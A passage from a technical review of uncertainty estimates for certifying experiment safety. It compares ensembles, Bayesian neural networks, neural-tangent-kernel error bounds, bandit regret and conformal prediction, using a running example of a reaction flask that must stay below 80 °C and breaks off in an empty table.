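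Results were worse on PEMS, where the task is to predict speeds at unmeasured points on the road network. One baseline ignores the road network and always predicts the average speed with the same spread.

| Method on PEMS | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Root-mean-square speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
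| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble's predictions were more accurate than the constant, but the ensemble was so overconfident that the constant gave the true speeds about 2.8 times as much probability density. The Gaussian process became less certain away from the measured points. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at points whose speeds were in the training data. The comparison favors the Gaussian process, because traffic speed varies smoothly along roads and the dataset has no other informative features that a network could use.

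Vieira and colleagues tested where the small gains came from by keeping the ensemble's averaged prediction but replacing its variance with that of one randomly chosen member, which discards the disagreement. On QM9 and Artnetviews, this did almost as well as the full ensemble, so the benefit came from averaging five slightly different predictions, and the disagreement added almost nothing. In regression the epistemic variance was well below the aleatoric variance, whereas an earlier study of images had found it about five times as large.

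Neural networks can disagree little and still be wrong. When Vieira and colleagues tested on parts of two network datasets that differed from the training data, accuracy fell sharply (on Artnetviews, the share of variance explained dropped from 60% to 36%), and the ensemble's advantage stayed below 3%. Ensembles of ten showed the same pattern. The members had found different weights that computed nearly the same function. The weights must have differed, because averaging them into one network generally made it worse than a single member.

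Vieira and colleagues explain this by smoothing. Message passing makes neighbouring points in a graph look alike, so each network's predictions change little from one point to the next. The difference between a member and the ensemble mean must then also change little between neighbours. At points with training labels the difference is close to zero, since every member fits the labels, and a quantity that starts near zero and changes slowly cannot grow large. If the members fit the labels exactly, the total epistemic variance V over all points satisfies

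V ≤ (ρ − E) / λ.

Here ρ is the upper limit on the average roughness of the predictions, where roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbours. E is the least roughness possible for a function that fits the labels, and λ is larger when the unlabelled points are closely connected to labelled ones. With two labelled points, λ is 2 for a single unlabelled point between them and about 0.1 for a chain of nine unlabelled points between them. If ρ − E is 1, the variance is at most 0.5 for the single point, and the total variance is at most about 10 for the chain.

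The bound does not depend on whether the smooth predictions are correct. It is consistent with the result on Chameleon, where neighbours often have different values and the ensemble gained most. But it applies only to predictions for points within one graph, whereas MolHIV and QM9 require one prediction per molecule. The lack of useful disagreement about molecules, which matters most for certifying experiments, therefore still has no proven explanation.

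### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from the fact that the average of 25 independent networks varies only a fifth as much as one network. If each member of an ensemble were an average of 25 such networks, the spread between members would be 1 °C where the spread between individual networks was 5 °C. Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers and grouped them into sub-ensembles. As the sub-ensembles got larger, the disagreement between them on unfamiliar images fell sharply and became a slightly worse signal for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

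Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work internally like an average of several smaller networks. Widening small digit-recognition networks by a factor of up to 64 left their accuracy about the same but made them disagree less with one another, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one of the widest networks, and these disagreed almost as much as a full ensemble of separately trained networks. This is consistent with the hypothesis, though Kirsch does not regard it as proof.

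In the digit experiment, wider networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but their disagreement separated the two slightly better. A ranking is enough for deciding which cases to examine first, but a certificate also needs the size of the disagreement to be right, because it compares μ + βσ with a fixed limit in degrees.

The most extensive measurements come from language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits a model's avoidable prediction loss into a visible part, which averaging an ensemble removes, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share it. Both fall as a power of model size. For a tenfold increase in size, the visible part falls by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and the invisible part by 32% to 53%. The invisible part falls faster in every family, so disagreement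 reveals a growing share of the avoidable loss, although the estimated growth depends on an uncertain figure for the unavoidable loss. This is encouraging for ensembles of large models, but the result is an average over huge amounts of text, and the members could still all make the same error about a dangerous protocol.

These figures are for models trained separately from the start, or nearly so. Few laboratories could afford that, and they would more likely adapt one large pretrained model five times. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately on the same data in different orders. Sharing half of the training removed about 63% of the disagreement, and their formula predicts that sharing 90% would remove about 82%. Since this measure behaves like a variance, σ would fall to about 61% of its value in the first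 case and 42% in the second. Adapting the shared model with LoRA, a popular technique that trains small add-on weights and takes little compute, cut the disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

Rewarding the members for disagreeing increased the spread, but mostly by making each of them worse. Disagreement can also vanish when training goes well. Young trained eight-network ensembles on an artificial problem with a fact that the data could not reveal. As training continued, the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The networks had all learned to give the same hedged prediction. A certifier that relied on disagreement would have missed the uncertainty, even though it was still visible in the whole predicted distribution.

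### How well disagreement ranks the errors

Even a σ of the wrong size would be useful if the predictions with the largest σ were the most wrong. Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, tested this for seven methods: a Gaussian process, Bayesian linear regression and five variants of a convolutional network, including an ensemble of five. Their three protein datasets covered GB1's binding, the stability of a virus shell and the heat tolerance of proteins from 13 species. They divided the data into training and test sets in eight ways, ranging from random splits to severe shifts, such as training on single mutants of GB1 and testing on variants with more mutations.

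The ensemble was often among the most accurate of the network methods and also among the worst calibrated. This agrees with the poor scores Parkinson and Wang reported for ensembles on protein data. The calibration was poor partly because Greenman and colleagues used only the spread of the five predictions as σ and left out the noise term. Few methods of any kind combined high coverage with narrow intervals when the intervals extended two σ either side of the prediction. For high-risk uses, Greenman and colleagues recommend putting coverage first and accepting wider intervals.

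The correlation between a prediction's uncertainty and its error was generally much weaker than the correlation between predicted and true values. On the hardest splits it was close to zero for most methods and in some cases negative. When the correlation is near zero, a certifier rejects protocols almost regardless of whether its predictions about them are accurate. The uncertainty did not help with optimization either, since choosing the highest predictions did at least as well.

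In other fields, too, disagreement tracks error less well far from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studies networks that predict how an environment will respond to a series of actions. Disagreement among five networks trained from different starting points had a rank correlation with error of 0.678 for actions like those in the training data, but 0.027 for random actions. Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

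For networks that predict the forces between atoms, *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) cites evidence that an ensemble's uncertainty can level off or fall as its errors grow outside the training data. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) likewise reports that an ensemble classed some atoms with large errors as familiar.

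Ensembles sometimes give a clear warning. In *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks to predict the energy and forces of acrolein, a small molecule that can take two shapes, called trans and cis. The training data contained only the trans shape. For cis and the shapes in between, both the uncertainty and the errors were much larger, and the two were strongly correlated. This shift was a gradual change in the geometry of one familiar molecule, which is probably easier to detect than a new chemical group. The networks also differed in width, learning rate and activation function, as well as in their random starts.

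Diversity may also explain the best result for ensembles in biology. *ImmUQBench* (Qayyum, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for predicting whether a protein provokes an immune response, which can be a serious hazard in a protein drug. The 7,216 proteins came from viruses, bacteria and human tumours. When training and test proteins had the same origin, the ensemble scored best on nearly all measures of uncertainty. When the origins differed, the ensemble and evidential learning, a single-network method, were the most consistent. However, the ensemble did poorly on most measures when trained on viruses and tested on tumours.

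Each of the ensemble's five networks used a different protein language model to encode the sequences, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes than five copies of one network. But five encoders also supply more information than one, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the benefit came from disagreement and how much from better inputs. Five different encoders are still a better choice than five random starts for a laboratory that can use either.

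### Recalibrating on held-out experiments

If σ ranks errors well but has the wrong size, the usual remedy is to correct it after training. The chemist sets some past runs aside, compares the ensemble's σ with its actual errors on them, and fits a rule for estimating the size of the error from σ. The simplest rule multiplies every σ by the same number. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a curve of any shape that never decreases, so a prediction with a larger original σ never ends up with a smaller corrected one.

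Recalibration can work very well on data like the held-out set. Garain and colleagues also trained eight graph networks to predict a measure of molecular size on QM9, and isotonic regression cut the ensemble's calibration error from 0.27 to 0.01. The original intervals were too wide, whereas those on PEMS were too narrow, so a laboratory can't assume which error its own ensemble will make.

The correction does not help where σ fails to rank the errors, because under either rule two protocols with the same original σ receive the same corrected σ. If an ordinary protocol and the azide protocol both have a prediction of 62 °C and a σ of 1.6 °C, the certifier must accept both or reject both. Held-out runs cannot reveal the difference, because they contain no azides either. Young proves that when the available data look the same whether or not a hazard exists, more data of that kind cannot reduce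 the uncertainty about it. One observation of a different kind might reduce it, but in the flask example that observation would be a run with an azide.

None of these studies measured the false certification rate for a safety limit. The protein and immune-response benchmarks report averages over all predictions, and Vieira and colleagues scored whole predictive distributions. Garain and colleagues came closest. They trusted a prediction if 2σ was less than a set tolerance, then counted the trusted predictions with errors above that tolerance. The table gives their counts for acrolein before and after isotonic regression.

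| Prediction | Trusted before | Of these, wrong | Trusted after | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, tolerance 1 kcal/mol | 5,226 | 11 (0.2%) | 5,904 | 46 (0.8%) |
| Force, tolerance 10 kcal/mol/Å | 3 | 0 | 4,546 | 61 (1.3%) |

On QM9, the corrected ensemble accepted only 37 molecules. The corrected evidential network accepted 3,307, of which 86 (2.6%) had errors above the tolerance. About 12% of all test molecules had errors that large, so the filter removed most of the bad predictions.

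These low rates are not rates of unsafe experiments, because an error above the tolerance does no harm if the true value is still far below the safety limit, and because no optimizer had chosen the molecules. Recalibration also made the filter less strict and therefore more useful. For the energies, it added 678 trusted predictions, of which 35 (5.2%) were wrong. That is roughly what good calibration implies, since a normally distributed error exceeds two σ in about 4.6% of cases. But the added predictions are the ones closest to the cut-off, and a search for high yields tends to choose protocols whose upper bounds lie just below the limit. A chemist who read the 0.8% as the risk of each chosen run could therefore underestimate that risk by a factor of six or more.

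## Bayesian neural networks and error bounds for trained networks

The spread of an ensemble depends on the random weights its members start from, and a chemist rarely chooses those weights to match what she knows about the reaction. With a Bayesian neural network, the user explicitly states a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data from past runs to give a posterior. The uncertainty in the predictions then follows from stated assumptions, as it does with a Gaussian process. In practice nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, and even an exact posterior would contain no information about a hazard that both the prior and the data leave out.

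### From one set of weights to many

Let w stand for all the weights, p(w) for the prior, and p(y | x, w) for the probability that a network with weights w gives to a reading y from protocol x. The prior is usually a normal curve centred on zero for each weight. After the runs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, the posterior is

p(w | data) = p(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) / ∫ p(w′) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w′) dw′

and the prediction for a new protocol, called the posterior predictive distribution, is

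p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw.

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of every possible network, weighting each by its posterior probability. The two rival models of the reaction predict 72 °C and 95 °C for the new protocol. If the posterior gives each of them half the weight, the mean is 83.5 °C with a standard deviation of 11.5 °C, and the certifier rejects the protocol. Ordinary training with weight decay instead keeps only the set of weights with the highest posterior density.

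The integrals run over every weight in the network. *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage Operations* (2025) gives the usual reasons why they are intractable: there are too many weights, and the posterior has an irregular shape. All practical methods therefore approximate them.

### What each approximation leaves out

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by treating a set of weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the accepted positions follow the posterior in the long run. The prediction is the average of the sampled networks' predictions. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*,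 call HMC the gold standard but put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Stochastic gradient HMC needs less computation because it calculates each step from a small batch of data, but this can distort the result.

HMC is exact only with unlimited samples. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) ran chains of 100 steps and discarded the first 10. Even for small image classifiers, this took hours on eight graphics processors. Suppose a theory in which a dangerous side reaction occurs has 1% of the posterior probability. Ninety independent samples would have a 40% chance of missing it, and successive samples from a chain are not fully independent. Missing it hardly affects an average prediction, but it matters a good deal if the chemist wants to keep the risk below 1%.

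The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves at the trained weights and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. The covariance Σ of that distribution is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. If d(x) lists the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, the epistemic variance is approximately

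σ²(x) = d(x)ᵀ Σ d(x).

This shortcut needs no retraining, but it describes only one peak. If training produced the model that predicts 72 °C, and plausible changes to the weights move that prediction by about 1 °C, the upper bound with β = 2 is 74 °C. The calculation leaves out the rival model that predicts 95 °C. Variational inference, the other common shortcut, uses the closest match from a simple family of distributions. Foong and colleagues found that its popular version, which treats the weights as independent, is overconfident in gaps between clusters of data.

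Last-layer methods freeze the whole network except its final weighted sum. The frozen layers turn an experiment into features φ(x), and the output is linear in the remaining weights, so if the output is a temperature with normal noise, Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution over those weights. In one image test by Kristiadi and colleagues, a last-layer Laplace approximation took 1.7 seconds to make its predictions, while two approximations that covered all layers took 100 and 151 seconds. Last-layer methods ignore uncertainty about the features, however. If the frozen layers map the azide reagent to the same features as a familiar one, both get the same variance, as in deep kernel learning.

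### A ceiling on far-away confidence

An ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray away from the data. For two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a normal distribution over the weights keeps the limit lower. If m(x) is the lead of one class's score over the other and v(x) is the variance of that lead, then

confidence ≈ logistic( |m(x)| / √(1 + πv(x)/8) ), with logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

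Far out on a ray the network is linear, so the lead grows in proportion to distance, and so does its standard deviation √v. Their ratio settles at a constant. For the last-layer version, the limit of the confidence is at most

logistic( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) ),

where μ is the mean of the last-layer weights and λ is their smallest variance in any direction.

How much this helps depends on the numbers. In the chemist's coolant classifier, the lead for "safe" grows by 0.2 for each degree the coolant gets colder. Suppose the posterior standard deviation of this slope is τ, and ignore all other uncertainty.

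| Coolant colder by (°C) | Fixed weights | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (edge of the data) | 73% | 72% | 70% | 65% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 93% | 80% |
| 80 | 99.99997% | 99.6% | 95% | 82% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 83% |

A 99% confidence requirement excludes every distant protocol when τ = 0.1, but allows coolant 80 degrees colder than usual when τ = 0.05. Confidence also rises with distance in every column. More data can make the problem worse, because τ typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. Sixteen times as many runs, all at ordinary coolant temperatures, would lower τ from 0.2 to 0.05 and raise the limit from 83% to 99.8%.

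A wider prior lowers the bound on confidence far from the data, but it also lowers confidence near the data. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior's width to balance accurate predictions on familiar images against uncertainty on random noise, so confidence far from the data depends partly on the noise they chose. In two-class tests on noise images brightened a hundredfold, average confidence was at least 98.8% for the ordinary networks and between 51% and 68% for the Bayesian ones. The theorem does not cover more than two classes, and on ten classes of handwritten digits the last-layer method remained 99.9% confident about extremely bright noise. One of the all-layer approximations, which take more computation, reduced this to 56%.

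### Making uncertainty outgrow the prediction

The ceiling exists because the standard deviation grows only as fast as the lead. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, make it grow faster by adding infinitely many ReLUs, which switch on at ever greater distances from the data. A unit that switches on at distance u contributes (c − u)² to the variance at distance c. Summing over all the units that are on by then gives

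a ∫₀ᶜ (c − u)² du = a c³/3,

where a sets the scale. The standard deviation now grows as c^1.5 while the lead still grows as c, so their ratio falls to zero and confidence falls to an even split between the classes, however many there are. The extra units have random weights with mean zero and almost no variance near the data, so the user can add them after training without changing the network's average predictions.

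With a = 0.001 and τ = 0.05, the coolant classifier's confidence at the edge of the data falls from 72% to 71%. At 80 degrees colder, it falls from 99.6% to 85%, so a 99% threshold would reject the prediction. No possible temperature drop would bring confidence down to an even split, since it would still be 63% at 1,000 degrees colder, which is physically impossible.

The theorem concerns classifiers, but the same growth rates matter for a predicted temperature. Suppose the mean is 84 − 0.8c and the uncertainty is τc. With β = 2, the upper bound keeps falling as c grows if τ is below 0.4 °C per degree, so the certifier passes every sufficiently distant protocol. With cubic variance, the upper bound must eventually turn upwards and cross 80 °C, however steeply the mean falls.

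An unfamiliar molecule can lie close to the data by any simple measure of distance, so uncertainty that rises only far from the data may rise too late. The basic extension has little effect close to the data, so Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig also applied it to the features in the network's hidden layers. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepted. For handwritten digits, that share fell from 24.8% to 3.6%, but for a harder dataset with 100 classes it fell only from 69.5% to 63.0%. These best results came from tuning the extension on artificial outliers, which also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse.

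### When an exact posterior misleads

Better approximations do not always give better predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues report that an HMC network was over five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary photographs. On heavily pixelated versions, the HMC network was 44% accurate and the single network was 69% accurate. Pixelation is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcomes stays the same. On handwritten digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

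Izmailov and colleagues traced the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. The corner pixels of the digit images are always black, with a value of zero, so their weights have no effect on the fit, just like the weight on an azide input that is zero in every past run. If the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights on the corners, and when fog makes the corners grey, those weights distort the prediction. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the same weights to zero, so fog in the corners doesn't affect the prediction.

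The same happens when inputs always vary together. If every past run of the flask had a total volume of 500 mL, the runs carry no information about the effect of a larger batch. Larger batches have less cooling surface for their volume and are a well-known cause of overheating.

Randomness in an untested weight can help a certifier, because it widens the interval for exactly those protocols that differ from past ones in an untested way. But the size of this randomness comes entirely from the prior, so two exact posteriors can fit the data equally well and still give very different bounds. Suppose the network predicts 62 °C for the azide protocol. If the prior allows the azide input to shift the temperature by a standard deviation of 5 °C, the upper bound with β = 2 is 72 °C, and the posterior probability of exceeding 80 °C is about 0.02%. If the prior standard deviation is 20 °C, the bound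 is 102 °C and the probability is 18%.

A standard prior gives every input the same width, whether the input records an azide group or the supplier's catalogue number. It also makes a large cooling effect as likely as a large heating effect. A chemist could widen the prior by hand for inputs such as azides, but only for hazards she already has in mind.

Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy with a prior that gives little variance to first-layer weights in directions that the training data do not cover. This is sensible for images, where fog does not change which digit a picture shows. In the flask experiment, the same prior would shrink the estimated effect of azides towards zero and remove the warning. A general-purpose prior over weights cannot determine whether an unfamiliar input is irrelevant or dangerous, because that depends on the chemistry.

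### Which surrogate finds the best experiment

Li, Rudner and Wilson tested whether Bayesian networks could replace Gaussian processes in ordinary Bayesian optimization. They compared a standard Gaussian process with HMC, stochastic gradient HMC, a linearized Laplace approximation, ensembles of five networks, deep kernel learning and infinite-width networks. Most networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. The problems included six standard test functions, six applications such as tuning a lunar lander and designing a material to absorb oil spills, and several artificial tasks with up to about 6,200 inputs. Every method used the same rule for choosing the next experiment, and most comparisons averaged ten repetitions.

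In the limit of infinite width, a neural network's prior over functions is exactly a Gaussian process. The output of a layer with random weights is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it approaches a normal distribution as the number of units grows. The architecture determines the Gaussian process's kernel, which depends on more than the distance between two experiments and requires no training.

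No method was best on every problem. HMC was generally the best inference method for fully Bayesian finite-width networks. Standard Gaussian processes did well on the usual test functions and gave the best results on the lunar lander and mobile-phone coverage problems, while Bayesian networks did clearly better on a pest-control problem. Infinite-width networks performed strongly overall and were the best choice in high dimensions, where the Gaussian process did badly.

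Ensembles often stopped improving well short of the best result. Li and colleagues found that the members were more alike when trained on fewer data points, so the ensemble could become less uncertain as data became scarcer. Safety certification requires uncertainty to rise when data are scarce, especially in the first few runs. Ensembles did much better on a 200-dimensional task that started with 2,000 points, but typical optimization benchmarks rarely use more than about 600 points.

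The high-dimensional result is partly due to a weak competitor. The Gaussian process's length-scale prior had a mean of 0.5 regardless of the number of inputs, whereas newer work scales the prior with the dimension. Some of the high-dimensional functions were also random neural networks, which suit a kernel derived from a neural network, but the infinite-width method won on polynomials as well, so this does not explain the whole result.

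These scores measure the best result each search found. The tests included no unsafe experiments, so a surrogate was not penalized for choosing a point that would be dangerous in a laboratory. A surrogate can also optimize well with implausible uncertainty estimates. When Li and colleagues searched over 200 HMC designs for the phone-coverage task, the chosen design assumed a noise variance of 26.3, although they had rescaled the outcomes to a total variance of 1. In the flask, if peak temperatures varied by 5 °C between protocols, this would be like assuming that the thermometer is off by 26 °C.

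One follow-up test, which is more relevant to safety, used hybrids that took the mean from one surrogate and the uncertainty from another. In higher dimensions, the best combination of HMC and the Gaussian process used HMC's mean and the Gaussian process's uncertainty. Infinite-width networks also tended to have better means than the Gaussian process, though on the largest problem their uncertainty was better too. If this pattern holds for safety constraints, a laboratory might gain more from a network's mean than from its σ. But this test, too, scored optimization performance, so it is only indirect evidence about σ.

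### Very wide networks as kernel methods

An infinite-width Bayesian neural network is a Gaussian process, so the error bound μ ± βσ already applies to it if we know the constraint function's norm under the network's kernel. Extending the bound to a finite network trained by gradient descent is harder and usually relies on the neural tangent kernel.

In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly during training for the output to change a lot. The network then stays close to a straight-line approximation around its starting weights W₀:

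f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + (W − W₀)ᵀ g(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at initialization. The model is linear in the weights, with g(x) as fixed features, so training it amounts to regression with the kernel k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′). The neural tangent kernel is the limit of this kernel as the width grows to infinity.

Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, use this to bound the error of a trained network. With probability at least 1 − δ,

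|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ Ct/(λm) + βσ(x),

σ²(x) = g(x)ᵀ (λI + Σᵢ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(x).

Here h is the true function, t the number of runs, m the width, λ the strength of the penalty on the weights, and C a constant left unspecified in the theorem. The multiplier β equals S + 2ν√log(1/δ) plus terms that vanish as the network gets wider and trains for longer, where S is the RKHS norm of h under the neural tangent kernel and ν measures the noise.

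So the error bound again depends on an unknown norm, now for a kernel about which a chemist has even less intuition. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) points out that existing safe algorithms for several constraints need such a norm for each constraint. With these algorithms, a laboratory with limits on temperature, pressure and gas release would have to justify three norms. The paper replaces the norms with bounds on slope.

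The theorem also assumes that the choice of experiments is independent of the noise in the readings. A safe search breaks this condition because it uses past readings to choose the next experiment. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, more neighbouring protocols enter the safe set, and the program may run one of them next. The theorem gives the required width only as an unspecified polynomial in the number of runs and other quantities, so a user cannot check whether a particular network is wide enough. It also requires every input to be a vector of length one, so doubling all the settings of a protocol would leave the network's input unchanged unless the encoding records their overall size separately.

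Last-layer methods have a similar problem. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) derives a confidence bound for a network with uncertainty only in its last layer, and the bound contains an extra term for the bias of the learned features. If those features cannot represent the effect of an azide, the 33 °C error comes from this bias, which σ does not measure.

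### A bound for networks of ordinary width

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (Oliveira, May 2026) avoids the straight-line approximation by putting a kernel on the weights instead of the experiments. For a fixed protocol x, the network's output is a function of its weights θ, written g(x, ·). If this function belongs to the RKHS of the weight kernel, the inner product of g(x, ·) and g(x′, ·) defines a kernel on experiments, and every network of that architecture lies in the new kernel's RKHS.

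The advantage is that the training problem becomes simple in the larger space. As a function of the weights, the loss can have many valleys. As a function of the predictions, it is bowl-shaped, and the standard argument for kernel regression applies. Oliveira obtains, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all x and all rounds,

|g(x, θₜ) − g(x, θ*)| ≤ 2βₜσₜ(x),

where θₜ are the trained weights and θ* are weights that reproduce the true function. One βσ covers the gap between the truth and the best-fitting function in the larger space, and the other covers the gap between that function and the trained network. This is the form that a whole-run certificate needs, and it allows each experiment to depend on earlier readings. The conditions compare as follows.

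| | Salgia and colleagues | Oliveira |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Very wide, with zero output before training | Any width; smooth activations satisfy the conditions |
| True function | Lies in the space of the neural tangent kernel | Equals the network exactly at some setting of its weights |
| Training | Enough steps at a small learning rate | Finds the lowest possible penalized loss |
| Noise | Tails no heavier than a normal curve's | The same, for the slope of the loss at the true function |
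| Choice of experiments | Independent of the noise | May depend on earlier readings |
| Unknown constants | Norm of the true function, required width | Distance from the starting network to the true function, scale of the kernel |

Training is a practical weak point because ordinary optimizers do not guarantee the lowest possible loss. The requirement that some weights reproduce the reaction exactly is also strong, and a laboratory cannot verify it from finite data.

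Oliveira bounds one of the unknowns. If the kernel on the weights never exceeds κ², the distance from the starting network to the true function is at most 2κ, whatever the reaction. The unknown is then the scale of the kernel on experiments, which must be large enough to cover everything the network can represent. With a Matérn kernel on M weights, the norm that sets this scale involves derivatives of the network with respect to its weights up to an order above M/2, which is more than 1,000 for a network with 2,000 weights. The proof establishes that the scale is finite but doesn't give its value, which could easily be too large to certify anything.

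The σₜ in the bound is the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, typically with an ordinary Matérn kernel, rather than the network's own uncertainty. With 50 settings and a short length scale, it stays near its starting value almost everywhere, as before. Under the same assumptions, the first half of Oliveira's proof gives an interval for kernel regression that is half as wide as the network's. A network may well predict more accurately than kernel regression, but this doesn't narrow the interval the theorem gives.

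### Low regret leaves room for accidents

Most of these bounds exist to prove something else. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its regret is the total shortfall from always picking the best option:

R(T) = Σₜ [ f(x*) − f(xₜ) ]

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) introduced NeuralUCB, which picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. Its analysis relies on the neural tangent kernel.

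Low regret permits bad rounds as long as they become rare. Suppose each run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the flask overheats, and that regret over T runs is at most √T. Over 200 runs, this allows 14 overheated flasks. They would tend to come early, when the algorithm has the least data, and the guarantee gives no way to identify them in advance. NeuralUCB's search rule is also the opposite of a safety rule, because it tries options whose rewards could be high, whereas a certifier rejects protocols whose temperatures could be too high.

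The regret theorems don't give a usable number either. They describe how fast regret grows, usually without the constants, and some of the growth rates are too high to guarantee anything. According to Salgia and colleagues, the early bounds for ReLU networks generally grow faster than the number of rounds, T, when there is more than one input dimension. With 10 dimensions the rate is T^1.4, or about 1,700 for 200 rounds, although the regret cannot exceed 200 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A later algorithm reduced the rate to T^0.95, or about 153 for 200 rounds. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) constructs a case in which NeuralUCB's bound grows at least in proportion to T, so the bound would not rule out an algorithm that never improves.

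Oliveira's regret theorem has the rate √T · (log T)^p, which looks much better, but the exponent p increases with an effective dimension that can be as large as the number of weights. If that dimension were only 100, p would exceed 26, and for 200 rounds the expression would be about 10²⁰. The theorem also requires a finite list of candidates with a single best one. It shows that the algorithm succeeds in the long run, but it gives no useful bound for a campaign of 200 flasks.

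In the accompanying experiment, the algorithm searched a grid of 41 points for 300 rounds. The true function was itself a small neural network, so the assumption about θ* could hold. In each round the algorithm trained a new network and tried the point with the highest prediction. Most of the ten runs returned to the best point repeatedly, but some visited it rarely or never. The algorithm did not calculate an interval, so the experiment did not test whether 2βσ could keep a search safe.

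## Conformal intervals when the model chooses the experiments

The error bounds for Gaussian processes and neural networks depend on properties of the constraint function, such as its norm, that a laboratory cannot check. Conformal prediction does not require such properties. It measures a model's errors on past experiments held out of training and uses them to set the margin for the next experiment. The model can be any neural network, even a badly calibrated one. But the experiments must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the next one is statistically like the earlier ones. A program that searches for better protocols violates this condition from the start.

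### From past errors to an upper bound

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes it for two-sided intervals, but the flask needs only the upper end:

1. Train the network on some of the past runs to get a prediction μ(x).
2. For each of the n remaining runs, the calibration set, compute the score sᵢ = yᵢ − μ(xᵢ), the number of degrees by which the peak exceeded the prediction.
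3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. Certify a new protocol if μ(x) + q is below 80 °C.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 4 °C, a protocol with a prediction of 74 °C has an upper bound of 78 °C and passes, while one with a prediction of 77 °C fails.

Running the new protocol would give a 100th score to rank with the other 99. If the 100 runs are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In that case it is no larger than q, and the true peak is at most μ(x) + q. This proof holds whatever the quality of the network, but a poor network has larger errors, which make q larger and the certifier stricter.

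This margin is the same for every protocol. Dividing each score by the network's uncertainty σ(x) gives the bound μ(x) + qσ(x) instead. This has the usual form μ + βσ, but β comes from data rather than from a norm. The bound also covers the noisy reading from an individual run, whereas the usual Gaussian-process certificate covers only the underlying value.

### The cost of promising rare failures

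If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets q to infinity and the certifier rejects everything. A finite bound therefore needs n ≥ 1/α − 1. For α = 0.001, that means at least 999 calibration experiments, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error among them.

Even then, the 0.1% failure rate is an average over all the calibration sets the laboratory might have collected. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that with a large calibration set, about half of the possible sets give a bound that fails more often than the stated rate. With 999 runs and α = 0.001, 37% of the possible sets give such a bound, and there is a 5% chance that the true failure rate is above 0.3%. The last column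 of the table shows how many runs a chemist needs to be 95% confident in her particular bound, using the largest error as the margin.

| Tolerated failure rate α | Runs for a finite bound | Runs for 95% confidence in that bound |
|---|---|---|
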